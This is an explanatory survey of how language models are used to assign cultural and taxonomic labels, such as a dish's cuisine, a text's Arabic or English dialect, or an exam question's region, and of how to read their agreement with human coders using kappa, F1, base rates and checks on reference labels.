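# Language models as annotators of cultural and taxonomic labels, and how their agreement with human coders is measured

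## Cultural and taxonomic labels, and what counts as agreement

Annotation, also called labelling or coding, means assigning each item in a collection to one or more categories under written rules. A codebook contains these rules, along with definitions and examples. A cultural label links an item to a people, place or tradition, such as a recipe to a cuisine, a tweet to a dialect, or an exam question to a region. A taxonomic label comes from an organised scheme, often with broad classes that contain narrower ones, as "stew" contains "beef stew". Since 2023, many researchers have used large language models to assign labels, and they usually justify the results by reporting how closely the model's labels match those of human coders. This level of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of label was assigned.

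### What a label can mean

A coder could label General Tso's chicken Taiwanese, Chinese-American or Hunanese, depending on whether they go by where the dish was invented, where people eat it now or the tradition its chef worked in. Wei (2025), in *Who is General Tso—and why does he have his own chicken dish?*, traces it to a 1953 banquet in Taipei, where the chef Peng Chang-kuei made it for a visiting American admiral. Peng came from Hunan and later ran Hunan-style restaurants in New York and Taipei. The dish is now common on takeout menus in the United States but rare in Taiwan.

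General Tso's chicken can defensibly be labelled Taiwanese, Chinese-American or Hunanese, though the case for Hunanese is weaker. Scientific American's *Chronicling the Creation of General Tso's Chicken* notes that Hunan has no long tradition of the dish and that many people there had never heard of it until recently. If one coder writes "Taiwanese" and another writes "Chinese-American", they may agree on all the facts about the dish but have answered different questions about it. An agreement statistic will still count their labels as a disagreement.

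*WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,414 dishes, with separate fields for the cuisine of origin, associated cuisines, area, country and world region. Dorayaki, a Japanese pancake filled with bean paste, has "Japanese", "Ueno", "Japan" and "Eastern Asia" in different columns. Yet one task in the same benchmark has models predict the place where a dish is "commonly consumed and originated", and no place meets both conditions for General Tso's chicken.

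Region labels divide in much the same way. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) sorts exam questions from 86 countries into four types. A physics problem has the same answer everywhere (region-agnostic), while a question about the speed limit has a different answer in each country (region-conditional). A question about a major historical event concerns one place, but English reference works cover it well (region-anchored). A question about a folk practice also concerns one place, but the practice may be described almost only in local sources (region-embedded). A single "region" column would not distinguish these types, and adding the question's language would not fix this, since Spanish and Arabic speakers live under many different sets of laws.

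Even a short sentence can have an ambiguous dialect label. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, found that translators from twelve countries, including Iraq and Tunisia, had written "Where is the station?" in exactly the same Arabic words. If an annotator is asked which dialect this is, the question could mean where the writer comes from, which has one answer, or whose speech it could be, which has at least twelve answers here.

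### Records, judgements and the shape of the scheme

Some labels can be checked against an outside record, such as a speaker's home town, the country that set an exam, or the location attached to some tweets. This check doesn't require a second coder, but it works only if the record and the label concern the same thing. Keleg and Magdy give the case of an Egyptian living in Kuwait, whose sentences in Egyptian Arabic are labeled Kuwaiti in a geotagged dataset. Some dataset builders keep only users who have tweeted from one place for ten months, which removes tourists but not long-term residents like him.

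Other labels exist only by judgement or convention. Anyone who was not at a ritual has to judge from an ethnographer's prose whether the dancers moved in unison. The categories themselves may also be a matter of choice. Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) point out in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* that Arabic dialects have no canonical grouping, and that two standard catalogues of the world's languages, Glottolog and Ethnologue, list 37 and 28 of them respectively. Studying a particular sentence more closely will not show which catalogue to use. Such labels can be right only relative to a codebook. For example, "Taiwanese" is the right label for General Tso's chicken if the codebook defines cuisine by place of origin.

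Schemes also differ in how many labels an item may carry. In a one-of-many scheme the coder picks exactly one category, while a multiple-label scheme lets the coder assign every category that applies. A nested scheme has levels. Arabic dialects, for example, can be grouped into five or six regions, more than twenty countries and over a hundred cities. Mistaking Jordanian for Syrian is then a smaller error than mistaking it for Moroccan, but a score computed on countries alone counts both errors equally.

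Keleg and colleagues asked 33 annotators, three from each of eleven countries, whether a speaker from their own country could have written each of a set of tweets. Of the 978 dialect sentences in the analysis, 56% were valid in more than one regional dialect, and about 12% were valid in all five. If a dataset gives such sentences one label each, some correct answers count as errors. Keleg and Magdy give a simple example: if 40% of sentences are valid in two dialects and the dataset lists only one of them, the expected accuracy of even a perfect classifier is at most 80%.

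Nested schemes may divide some cultures more finely than others. For *The World Wide Recipe* (2024), Magomere, Ishida and colleagues collected dishes from volunteers who described the food of their own communities. Nigerian contributors supplied adalu, úkwà and akìdì, three distinct dishes that fall under "pottage", a category in Nigeria much as "soup" is elsewhere. WorldCuisines has one entry for pottage, mapped to many countries, and ten for Italian stuffed pasta. Coders who follow a list like that will merge the Nigerian dishes every time, and so will agree perfectly on how to label them.

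### What a model does when it annotates

For each item, a researcher gives the model a prompt containing the item and the codebook, or the relevant part of it. The model generates text that names a category, and a script stores the answer. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) include their prompt in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*. It contains the name of a ritual, the name and definition of a feature, the permitted options and an excerpt from an ethnography, and it instructs the model to return only the number of one option. For example, it defines "synchronous singing" as two or more people singing the same melody and rhythm in unison, and the options are 0 for absent and 1 for present. The prompt is zero-shot, meaning that it contains no labelled examples. Goodall and colleagues also tried prompts that covered a whole group of features at once, and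 for some models they ran each prompt ten times and kept the most frequent answer.

A model can label the same item differently on different runs. For this reason, Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, treats a model coder as a specific combination of model version, prompt and sampling settings (which control how random the output is). Changing the prompt therefore creates a different coder, to which the earlier agreement figure doesn't apply.

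Researchers use language models as annotators partly because they are cheap. Haman found that several good models can code 50,000 short posts for a few dollars. Models can also take on jobs that would be hard to recruit people for. Romanou and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5.5 assign a regional type to more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages. Some material also has few qualified coders. Goodall and colleagues describe hundreds of thousands of pages of ethnography that only specialists can code, and their work is slow and expensive.

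Before 2023, researchers mostly trained assistants to annotate texts or paid crowd workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, who cost less but did worse on complex tasks and in languages other than English. Then Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave that spring's ChatGPT the same codebooks as their research assistants, along with tweets and news articles about politics and content moderation. They reported that it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at roughly a thirtieth of the price. They measured accuracy as agreement with the trained assistants, and only on texts where the assistants had agreed with each other, which excluded the hardest texts. Many studies followed, with no common standards, and in late 2024 Törnberg, in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*,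 called the field "something of an academic Wild West". The model Gilardi and colleagues tested is long obsolete. Haman's best low-cost models agree with the reference labels on 97–99% of items, far above that older model, but the test consists of clear cases, synthetic posts on which three stronger models had agreed unanimously.

### Reading the numbers

Labels are reliable if coders agree on them, and valid if they measure what the researcher set out to measure. Labels can be reliable without being valid. For example, in *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about food, five annotators from different culinary backgrounds answered the same 350 questions. Their pairwise agreement was 0.946, yet each of them was right only 86% to 87% of the time according to the answer key. If their mistakes had been independent, any two of them would have agreed on about 77% of the questions at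 most. They evidently tended to miss the same questions, and a majority vote of the five was no more accurate than the average annotator. The paper takes the high agreement as confirmation that the key is reliable, but it is equally consistent with a blind spot common to all five or with errors in the key.

Precision, recall and F1 compare a coder's labels with reference labels, which may come from an expert, a majority vote or a record of origin. Suppose 10 recipes in a collection of 100 are Peruvian, and a coder labels 8 recipes Peruvian, 6 of them correctly. Precision is the share of the coder's Peruvian labels that are correct, 6 out of 8 or 75%. Recall is the share of Peruvian recipes that the coder found, 6 out of 10 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.67. It is closer to the lower figure than to the higher one, so a coder who labeled all 100 recipes Peruvian would have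 perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.18. With many categories, researchers often report a macro-average, the plain mean of the scores for each category, which counts rare and common cuisines equally.

Raw agreement is the percentage of items on which two coders give the same label. It overstates how well they agree when one answer dominates. If two people each label a random tenth of the recipes "Peruvian", they will agree on about 82% of all the recipes. Chance-corrected agreement rescales the figure so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual measures are Cohen's kappa, for two coders, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles larger teams and ordered scales.

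The correction for chance agreement can be large. Goodall and colleagues had pairs of human coders judge whether people in a ritual sang, danced or moved in unison. The coders agreed on 89% of judgements, but mean kappa was only 0.57 because most rituals lack these features, which makes chance agreement likely. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software-engineering research, two people sorted papers into 22 problem types. They agreed on only 65.9% of the papers, but their kappa was higher, at 0.624, because few matches happen by chance with 22 categories.

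A low chance-corrected score also needs careful interpretation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four datasets in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. In each, human coders agreed on more than 85% of items, but alpha was below 0.45. In *CulTrace* (2025), two people labelled a model's intermediate reasoning along several dimensions. Their raw agreement averaged 0.95 and their kappa averaged 0.613. One dimension had a kappa of exactly 0 because one of them never used the label. Readers therefore need raw agreement, a chance-corrected score and the base rate, which is the share of items that belong to the category.

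### Three questions

Whether a model agrees with people is the easiest thing to find out, since it requires only a validation sample, a set of items that both humans and the model have labelled. In the main text of *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and human annotators chose the same regional type for 76% of a sample, with a kappa of 0.676. If the sample is typical, people would have labelled some 50,000 of the benchmark's questions differently from the model, but the agreement figures don't show which labels would be correct.

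To check whether labels are correct, a researcher needs more than another similar coder's opinion. The labels have to be compared with an outside record, if one exists, or assessed by someone better qualified to judge. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) uses an expert judge for educational data. Where human and model coders disagree, an independent expert chooses the better label without knowing who produced it. This can show that a model with low agreement gave good labels. When a label exists only by convention, however, the expert also has to rely on the codebook. If the codebook doesn't specify whether cuisine means origin or present use, there is no correct label for the expert to identify.

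Most people need to decide whether the model can replace a human coder, and the natural yardstick is how well another person would have done. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* reports that the model's kappa with the two human coders ranged from 0.640 to 0.801 on the 22 problem types, above the 0.624 between the humans. On a simpler three-way label, it ranged from 0.588 to 0.679, just under the human 0.680. These results seem to make a fair case for using the model in place of a coder, at least for the paper's purpose, which was to describe the distribution of topics across a whole literature rather than to establish that any single label was correct.

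What agreement shows depends on who the human coders are. The coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had no training, no pilot round and no chance to reconcile their differences, and the paper says that its comparison does not extend to trained experts. It also matters which items the model gets wrong. Haman warns that a model's mistakes can correlate with the characteristics a researcher wants to study. A model that labels French and Italian recipes almost perfectly but guesses at Nigerian ones may match the average human coder over a whole collection and still be useless to someone studying Nigerian food.

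## How well models label cuisine and country of origin

Current models can usually match a photograph of food to the name of the dish, but they are worse at identifying its cuisine. The difference depends on whether the label is a country or a region within one, and on whether the model receives the dish's name or only a picture.

### Regional cuisines from photographs

*CulturalMenuBench* provides the most detailed evidence. It covers 587 dishes from MeishiChina, a Chinese recipe-sharing website. In its ordinary questions, a model might, for example, see a finished dish and pick the matching name, ingredient list or instructions from four options. Leading models got 94–97% of these right. Other questions asked which Chinese regional cuisine a dish belonged to, such as Sichuan, Cantonese or Hakka, with four options drawn from 16 cuisines. Eight models scored between 38% and 56% on these,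 compared with 25% for guessing. The paper dates from September 2026, but the models tested on regional cuisine, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, are no longer the strongest available.

The regional test has 378 questions about 189 dishes. Each dish appears once as a finished plate and once as a series of cooking steps. Seven of the eight models did worse with the steps than with the finished plate, even though regional cuisines differ in technique as well as in looks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 60% to 52%.

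Even these scores probably overstate how well the models would label a real collection, where they would have to choose among all 16 cuisines. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score with four options is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 56% implies that *k* is about 41%, which would give a score of about 45% with 16 options.

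Accuracy also varied greatly by cuisine. Averaged over 11 model set-ups, it was 78% for Sichuan dishes, 30% for Shandong dishes and 19% for Anhui dishes. The researchers attributed this to appearance, because chilli oil and Sichuan peppercorns are visible in a photograph, while Anhui's braised ham and bamboo shoots don't look as distinctive. That is plausible, but the Anhui figure is based on seven dishes, so a single dish can move it by 14 points. The Shandong result is better evidence of a real weakness, because it covers 32 dishes and is barely above chance.

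The Sichuan figure measures only recall, so a model that chose Sichuan whenever it was uncertain would score well while mislabelling many dishes from elsewhere. Errors that favour famous cuisines are common, and a later section covers them. Different models also tended to do worse on the same cuisines (the average rank correlation between set-ups was 0.66), so using a second model as a check would catch fewer mistakes than if the models' errors were independent.

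### Near misses or guesses?

A coder who partly knows Chinese food should make near misses, calling a Hunan dish Sichuan more often than Cantonese. To test this for models, the researchers sorted the 16 cuisines into five families, one of which groups Sichuan, Hunan and Guizhou. Only 10–22% of the models' wrong answers were in the right family, and the researchers calculate that random guessing would give 18%. The rate was statistically indistinguishable from guessing in nine of the 11 set-ups and lower than guessing in the other two. Giving part credit for a related cuisine would therefore raise these models' scores only slightly.

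The 18% figure conflicts with an appendix to the paper, which says each question has at least one wrong option from the same family as the right answer. If so, a wrong guess would fall in the right family about a third of the time, and the models would be choosing related cuisines less often than chance, which is odd. The 18% is close to what you would get if the wrong options were drawn at random from the whole list. Either way, the models' mistakes don't favor related cuisines. But the researchers' stronger conclusion, that models guess when a dish has no visual giveaway, depends on the 18% being right.

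### People on the same task

Five people with different specialities, such as Sichuan and Hunan food or Cantonese and Fujian food, answered 100 of the regional questions. They scored between 55% and 65%, with an average of 61%, and their majority vote was right 69% of the time. Voting had not helped on the benchmark's general questions. It may have helped here because people who know different regions make different mistakes.

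The researchers compare the best models' 56% with the majority vote's 69%, a gap of 13 points. That is the right comparison for a project that can afford five coders per dish. For a project that would otherwise hire one person, the right comparison is with a single person's 61%. That five-point gap means little because the people answered only 100 questions, and even the 69% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The models answered all 378 questions, so part of either gap could come from the choice of questions.

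### Whether the reference labels are right

All of these scores assume that the reference labels are correct. The labels began as categories on the recipe site. The paper's first author alone then checked that each dish was typical of its cuisine and consulted reference works on how Chinese cuisines are classified. A further audit removed 25 items with the wrong cuisine and corrected the labels of 11 more. One of the removed items was "Mexican bread", a category of bread in Chinese bakeries that had been labelled "Mexican cuisine". If it had stayed in, a model that called it Chinese would have been marked wrong.

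If the 587 dishes are what remained after the audit, the audit found errors in about 6% of the labels. These were presumably the easiest errors to spot, since a Chinese bun labelled as Mexican is more noticeable than a Huaiyang dish labelled as coming from neighbouring Zhejiang.

The human answers give another reason for caution. Pairwise agreement among the five people was 0.634, which seems to be the plain share of matching answers. If so, two people agreed with each other about as often (63%) as one person agreed with the reference label (61%). This could happen if the reference labels are all correct but some dishes are easy to place and others nearly impossible, or if the labels are only one more informed opinion. An outside expert could show which explanation is right by reviewing the disputed dishes blind, as described earlier.

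### Countries from photographs

Models do better when the label is a country. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on the multiple-choice questions from WorldCuisines. It picked the right dish name 93% of the time and the right country 78%, compared with 88% and 67% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model. Scores were lower without options to choose from. Proprietary models named the right country for 54–67% of a new set of 243 items, three-quarters of them foods and the rest traditional clothes and musical instruments.

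Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *World in a Frame*, showed ten models pictures of 247 foods from 30 countries against a plain white background. When a model named the wrong country, it tended to choose one on the same continent as the correct country. Researchers who need only broad world regions could therefore expect better results than the country scores suggest.

Irawan and colleagues asked for the country a dish "originally comes" from, whereas Kim and colleagues asked for the country it is "most closely associated with". These can be different countries, as they are for General Tso's chicken.

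Both studies also found that other things in the picture affect how models label the food. Irawan and colleagues pasted a small flag into the corner of each photograph, at most a fifth of its width and height. When the flag was from a neighbouring country, GPT-5's accuracy in identifying the country fell from 67% to 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65% to 34%. In about four-fifths of its wrong answers, Gemini named the flag's country. Telling models to judge by the object and ignore its surroundings helped in some cases but not in others. Kim and colleagues placed foods in front of streets and landmarks from the food's own continent and from others, and accuracy in identifying the country dropped by up to 14 points.

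This matters when labelling photographs from restaurants, packaging or social media, which often show flags, shop signs and famous buildings. A photograph of ramen taken near the Eiffel Tower should still get the label "Japanese" if the codebook defines cuisine by tradition. Cropping the picture to the plate is a simple precaution, although neither study tested it on real collections.

People use such clues too. Zhang, Elsweiler and Trattner (2020), in *Visual Cultural Biases in Food Classification*, recruited 100 participants each from China, Germany and the United States. Each participant saw nine recipe photographs and guessed whether each came from Xiachufang, Kochbar or Allrecipes, popular recipe sites in those countries respectively. On average they were right 49% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When they mentioned writing in the picture, such as a Chinese caption or a German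 date, they were right 94% of the time.

A classifier trained on tens of thousands of photographs from the same three sites reached 89% accuracy. The reference label was the website, so a pad thai that a German cook posted on Kochbar counted as German. The classifier could do well by learning how each site's users light and edit their photographs, while participants could recognise a dish and still be marked wrong. The score therefore doesn't show that the classifier is better than people at recognising cuisine. The study provides better evidence about which people to choose as annotators. Participants who had lived in a country or visited it regularly were 11 to 14 points more accurate on photographs from that country's site than those who had not.

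### Dish names

Models label a dish's region better from its name than from its photograph. *CulturalMenuBench* tested this with the same 189 dishes and four options. The researchers first removed any words that revealed the cuisine, so "Sichuan snack red-oil wontons" became "red-oil wontons".

| Model | Finished-dish photograph | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.3% | 68.8% |
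| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 67.2% |

In a related experiment on 177 of the dishes, GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus each scored 67.8% when given both the name and the photograph, so the photograph seems to add nothing once the model has the name. Asking models to reason step by step about the photograph raised their scores by only one or two points.

The researchers conclude that models have learned which region a dish comes from but cannot retrieve this from an image. Part of the gap may arise because a photograph of, say, a brown braise doesn't contain enough information for anyone to identify the dish. Specialists in Chinese food got only 61% from pictures. Nobody tested them on the names, so it is unclear whether 70% is good by human standards, but it is too low to leave the labels unchecked. By the same reasoning as before, a model that scores 70% with four options would score about 62% with sixteen.

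Chinese cuisines may also be especially hard to label. In a small follow-up, the researchers took 50 dishes from Giallozafferano, an Italian recipe site, and asked four models which region of Italy each dish came from. Scores ranged from 56% to 80%, with the highest from GPT-5.1, which had scored 49% on the Chinese questions. Fifty dishes give only a rough indication, but the scores suggest that results for one country's regions will not carry over to another's.

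The main test of how well models identify a dish's country from its name is now out of date. In 2024, Magomere and colleagues gave three models the local names of dishes from World Wide Dishes, their volunteer-built collection, and asked which country each dish was from. They accepted any country the volunteers had listed. GPT-3.5 was right for 96% of Asian dishes and 91% of European ones, but only 61% of African ones. Two versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, scored 45% and 50% on the African dishes.

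The models sometimes labeled real dishes as nonexistent. Llama 3 labeled the Algerian dish aliwa tizalfawen "fictional" and then generated a false description of it as a lamb stew with dried fruit. Newer models very probably do better overall, but the gap between continents may remain, which matters to a researcher with many African dishes. The test shows that even an obsolete model could identify the origin of most Asian and European dishes from their names.

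### Written recipes

Labeling a whole written recipe, with its title, ingredients and method, is perhaps the most common task, but there seem to be very few tests of current models on it. A recipe contains more information than a dish's name, which should help, but the extra information can also mislead. For example, the foreign dishes on MeishiChina are often Chinese adaptations, and a model that relies on the ingredients could reasonably label some of them Chinese.

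*Epicure* (2026), a study of how ingredients relate to one another, includes a prompt for a model to tag single ingredients by cuisine. The prompt limits tags to distinctive markers, such as dashi for Japanese food, and leaves garlic, rice, chicken and most other ingredients untagged. This is sensible, because a model that had to choose a cuisine for garlic could only guess. The categories are uneven, however, because Japanese has its own while Chinese and Korean share one, so even accurate tags cannot separate Chinese from Korean food.

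A second paper with the same short title, *Epicure* (2026), reports using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for this kind of tagging. The researchers state that they validated all model outputs with automatic rules or human review. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it does not measure how often the tags were right, so that measurement is still missing for written recipes.

### Which cuisine labels to give to a model

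The evidence best supports using a model to assign national labels when it has the dish's name and the cuisine is widely documented. For less documented places, people from those communities should check the names, starting with African dishes. If only a photograph is available, the model's national label is a useful first guess, and cropping out the background may make it more reliable.

For regional labels, a model should work from the dish's name, and the photograph can be left out. A specialist should review the model's answers, since about three in ten were wrong even with only four options. The models tested so far label regions poorly from photographs alone, and a single human coder does not do much better. A project that has only photographs should use several coders who know different regions, or use national labels instead. For written recipes, published results are too limited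 to rely on, so a researcher will have to label a sample by hand and test the model on it.

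## How well models label dialects and language varieties

Much of what looks like poor dialect labelling comes from datasets that list only one dialect for a sentence that is valid in several. The best evidence is from Arabic.

### Errors that native speakers accept

Keleg and Magdy trained a small language model on geotagged tweets to assign each tweet to one of 18 Arab countries. The classifier labeled 51% of a second set of tweets correctly. They then recruited seven native speakers of different dialects and showed each speaker tweets that the classifier had wrongly assigned to their country. The speakers judged about 66% of the 490 tweets to be valid in their own dialect. If the same rate held for all of its errors, the classifier would have named an acceptable dialect for about 83% of tweets.

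The 83% figure is probably a little too high. Only one person judged each tweet, and Keleg and Magdy cite earlier findings that Arabic speakers accept too many sentences as belonging to their own dialect. The classifier also gets full credit for naming one acceptable dialect out of ten. Still, the 51% figure badly understates how well the classifier performs.

In Keleg and Magdy's earlier example, which had an accuracy ceiling of 80%, no sentence was valid in more than two dialects. In general, a perfect classifier's expected accuracy is *p*₁ + *p*₂/2 + *p*₃/3 and so on, where *p*ₙ is the share of sentences valid in *n* dialects. For the regional overlaps that Keleg and colleagues found, the ceiling is between 58% and 69%, depending on how many tweets were valid in two, three or four regions. A classifier that scores 60% on such data could therefore be close to the maximum.

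Dropping short sentences would not help much. Keleg and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.28) between a tweet's length and the number of countries where it was valid, and many tweets of 16 to 25 words were valid in several. Annotators also rated, on a four-level scale, how far each tweet departed from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety that all these countries share. This rating correlated more strongly with the number of countries (−0.52).

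Lists of distinctive words are also an unreliable way to identify dialects. Keleg and colleagues found 60 tweets containing at least one word from a published list of supposedly Egyptian words. Native speakers accepted 36 of the tweets as Egyptian, but only 21 as exclusively Egyptian. One word on the list means "someone" in Egyptian Arabic but "limit" in Standard Arabic, so it also appears in Tunisian tweets. A model that justifies a label with a single word may be making the same mistake.

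### Where the author lives and what speakers accept

Many Arabic datasets use the author's location as the reference label. The main alternative is to ask native speakers whether someone from their country could have written the sentence. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the two methods can give different labels with an Arabic sentence that translates as "Your smile, oh beautiful one, is worth a thousand other smiles." Annotators from Algeria, Palestine, Sudan and Yemen accepted it, while those from Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Tunisia did not.

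If the author tweeted the sentence from Algiers, the location label is "Algerian", which is correct but omits three other correct labels. If the author tweeted it from Cairo, the label is "Egyptian", which the Egyptian annotators rejected. A Sudanese person living in Cairo could easily have written it.

Mekky and colleagues also checked location labels with one native speaker from each of six countries. For each country, they trained a classifier to separate local tweets from the rest and noted which tweets were hard for it to learn. Among the easily learned tweets, the speakers did not accept 8 of 60 from their own country as being in their dialect, and they accepted 12 of 60 from elsewhere. They also accepted most of the hard-to-learn tweets from elsewhere. A model's label can therefore differ from the location label because the model has identified the dialect correctly.

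Location is the right reference for studying where people post from, but native speakers' judgements are better for studying the language itself. These judgements are expensive. Mekky and colleagues put the cost of having speakers from nine countries judge 1,120 tweets at up to $1,700.

### Giving a sentence more than one label

Since 2024, the main competition in Arabic dialect identification has scored systems against every country whose speakers accept a sentence as valid in their dialect. Each tweet in the training data still has only one label, based on location. A baseline system trained on that data could name several dialects per sentence but found only 40% of the acceptable ones.

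Mekky and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge each sentence separately for 18 national dialects. They compared its answers with native speakers' judgements of 120 sentences for eight countries. Averaged over the countries, GPT-4o accepted 66% of the sentences that native speakers accepted (its recall), and its macro-averaged F1 was 0.68. The sample is small, and a current model may well do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

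They then trained LahjatBERT, a small specialised model, on GPT-4o's labels combined with those of simpler classifiers. It achieved a macro-averaged F1 of 0.69 on 1,000 test sentences with judgements for 11 countries, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier system. These scores are not comparable with the accuracies above, because each country is now a separate yes-or-no question.

Newer models understand Arabic dialects. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 chose the culturally appropriate reply in 95% of conversations in dialect and 94% of those in Standard Arabic. When it was asked to write a reply in a particular country's dialect, an automatic language identifier recognised that dialect in only 45% of its replies. Some of the other replies may also have been acceptable in the requested dialect,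 since the identifier gives each reply only one label. Neither task involves labelling a text, so the 95% doesn't show that GPT-5 can tell Jordanian from Syrian Arabic.

### Nine varieties of English

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. Language models rewrote conversations generated in American English into the other varieties, following rules for vocabulary, spelling and grammar that native linguists had checked. The content stays the same across varieties, so a model cannot rely on place names or currencies. If every change in a conversation is also valid in another variety, that variety becomes a secondary label and counts as correct.

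Even with this allowance, the best models were right only about 70% of the time. They tended to label Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British, and Philippine English as American. Canadian English was the hardest:

| Model | Canadian text labelled Canadian | Canadian text labelled American |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 27% |
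| Qwen3-235B | 15% | 69% |

This may be partly because little in written Canadian English is unique to Canada. Canadians mostly follow British spelling but write "organize", so the best clue may be a combination, such as "colour" and "organize" in the same text. A model that relies on individual words will miss this combination.

Secondary labels make scoring fairer but can also reward guessing. Short conversations are often valid in several varieties, frequently including British or American English. Small models therefore scored better on short conversations than on long ones, although long ones contain more clues. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters did worse than a rule that always answers "British". Reports of accuracy on data with several valid labels should include the score of such a constant answer.

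The 70% may not hold for real text. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on their synthetic conversations, and its accuracy on the shortest ones rose from about 30% to about 90%. On real passages from the International Corpus of English, its accuracy rose only from 39% to 58%. The tuned model had evidently learned a good deal about how the synthetic conversations were built, as well as about English. Ordinary text would probably be harder than these passages, because Oh and colleagues had already removed those without dialect markers. The strongest model they name, Claude Opus 4.1, is from 2025, and newer models may do better on both kinds of text.

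### Spanish as a native speaker would answer

In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know the features of a variety, rather than whether they can label texts. They told nine models to answer as a native speaker of one of seven varieties of Spanish, then asked 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. One question was which verb you use for standing up, *levantarse* or *pararse*. A model that fails the test would struggle to label texts, but passing doesn't show that it would notice those features in a real paragraph.

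All nine models did best on Peninsular Spanish, the variety spoken in Spain. GPT-4o, the strongest, got 29 of 30 questions right when answering as a Spaniard and 28 as a speaker from the Río de la Plata region around Buenos Aires. It got only 21 as a Mexican or Central American, although Mexican Spanish has the most speakers. A variety's average score correlated at 0.94 with the number of words from its countries in a large collection of Spanish web text. With only seven varieties, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that models do better on varieties that appear more often in their training data.

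Some of the models' errors may come from the test. Its prompt for the Mexican and Central American variety describes a person born in "Mexico, Guatemala, Costa Rica, Honduras, Nicaragua, Panama or El Salvador", and no real speaker has a vocabulary typical of all seven. In another question, the expected answer for Spain is *este agua* ("this water"), which is common there, but most models chose the grammatically standard *esta agua*. A codebook for dialect labels has to specify whether the labels are based on common usage or standard grammar.

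### Swiss German and a human linguist

Few of these tests include a human score. *Can LLM Agents Identify Spoken Dialects like a Linguist?* (Bystrich, Hamm and colleagues, 2026) includes one for 80 recorded sentences of Swiss German. The task was to label each sentence as High Alemannic, here the speech of Zürich, Aargau and Lucerne, or Highest Alemannic, represented by the canton of Valais. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, received an automatic phonetic transcription of each sentence and a translation into Standard German. It was right 48% of the time, which is about chance.

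The researchers then gave the model material a linguist would use, including descriptions of regional features, a table of historical vowel changes and a worked example. They also split the task into steps, with one prompt for vowels and consonants and another for broader features. Accuracy rose to 58%. HuBERT, a speech model they had trained on 4,000 labelled clips, reached 66%, but it worked directly from the audio.

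The linguist, who co-wrote the paper, used the same transcriptions and reference material as GPT-4o mini and scored 72.5%. The linguist found too little evidence to decide on 22 clips, half of which the researchers counted as correct, and was right on 81% of the other 58. GPT-4o mini had to label every clip, and it chose Highest Alemannic for 57 of the 80, although only 40 were. The researchers say early tests suggested that an option to abstain might make the model worse, so the option is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

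With 80 clips, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even 58% is not clearly better than chance. The corpus has only one speaker per dialect, so four people supplied all the clips, and one person from Valais supplied half of them. We can learn very little about current models from these results. When the researchers compared a few outputs, GPT-5 matched the transcribed sounds to the right words almost perfectly, whereas GPT-4o mini invented transcriptions. They did not measure how well GPT-5 identifies the dialects.

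### The writer's native language

A related task is to identify a writer's native language from a text in English. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tried this on abstracts of computational linguistics papers, with eight possible labels: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They used two mid-sized open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. In the prompt, they instructed the models not to treat fluency as evidence of a native speaker and not to choose an English label without strong positive evidence.

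On papers from 2016 onwards, both models often answered American or British English, despite an instruction in the prompt meant to prevent this default. Qwen3-14B correctly labelled 38% of abstracts from 2015 or earlier but only 14.5% of those from 2023 to 2025, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on 1,600 labelled abstracts, it scored 73% and 63% on the same two periods, so the recent abstracts still contained clues that the untuned model had failed to use. The default to American or British English is one case of a wider bias towards dominant cultures, which a later section covers.

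The reference labels are estimates. Utami and Sasano inferred each author's native language from the author's name and the country of their institution, using a smaller Qwen model to estimate the name's likely origin. Someone with a Chinese name who grew up in Ohio and now works in Beijing would be labeled a native speaker of Chinese. Such errors lower the best possible score, but they cannot explain why so many of the answers are English.

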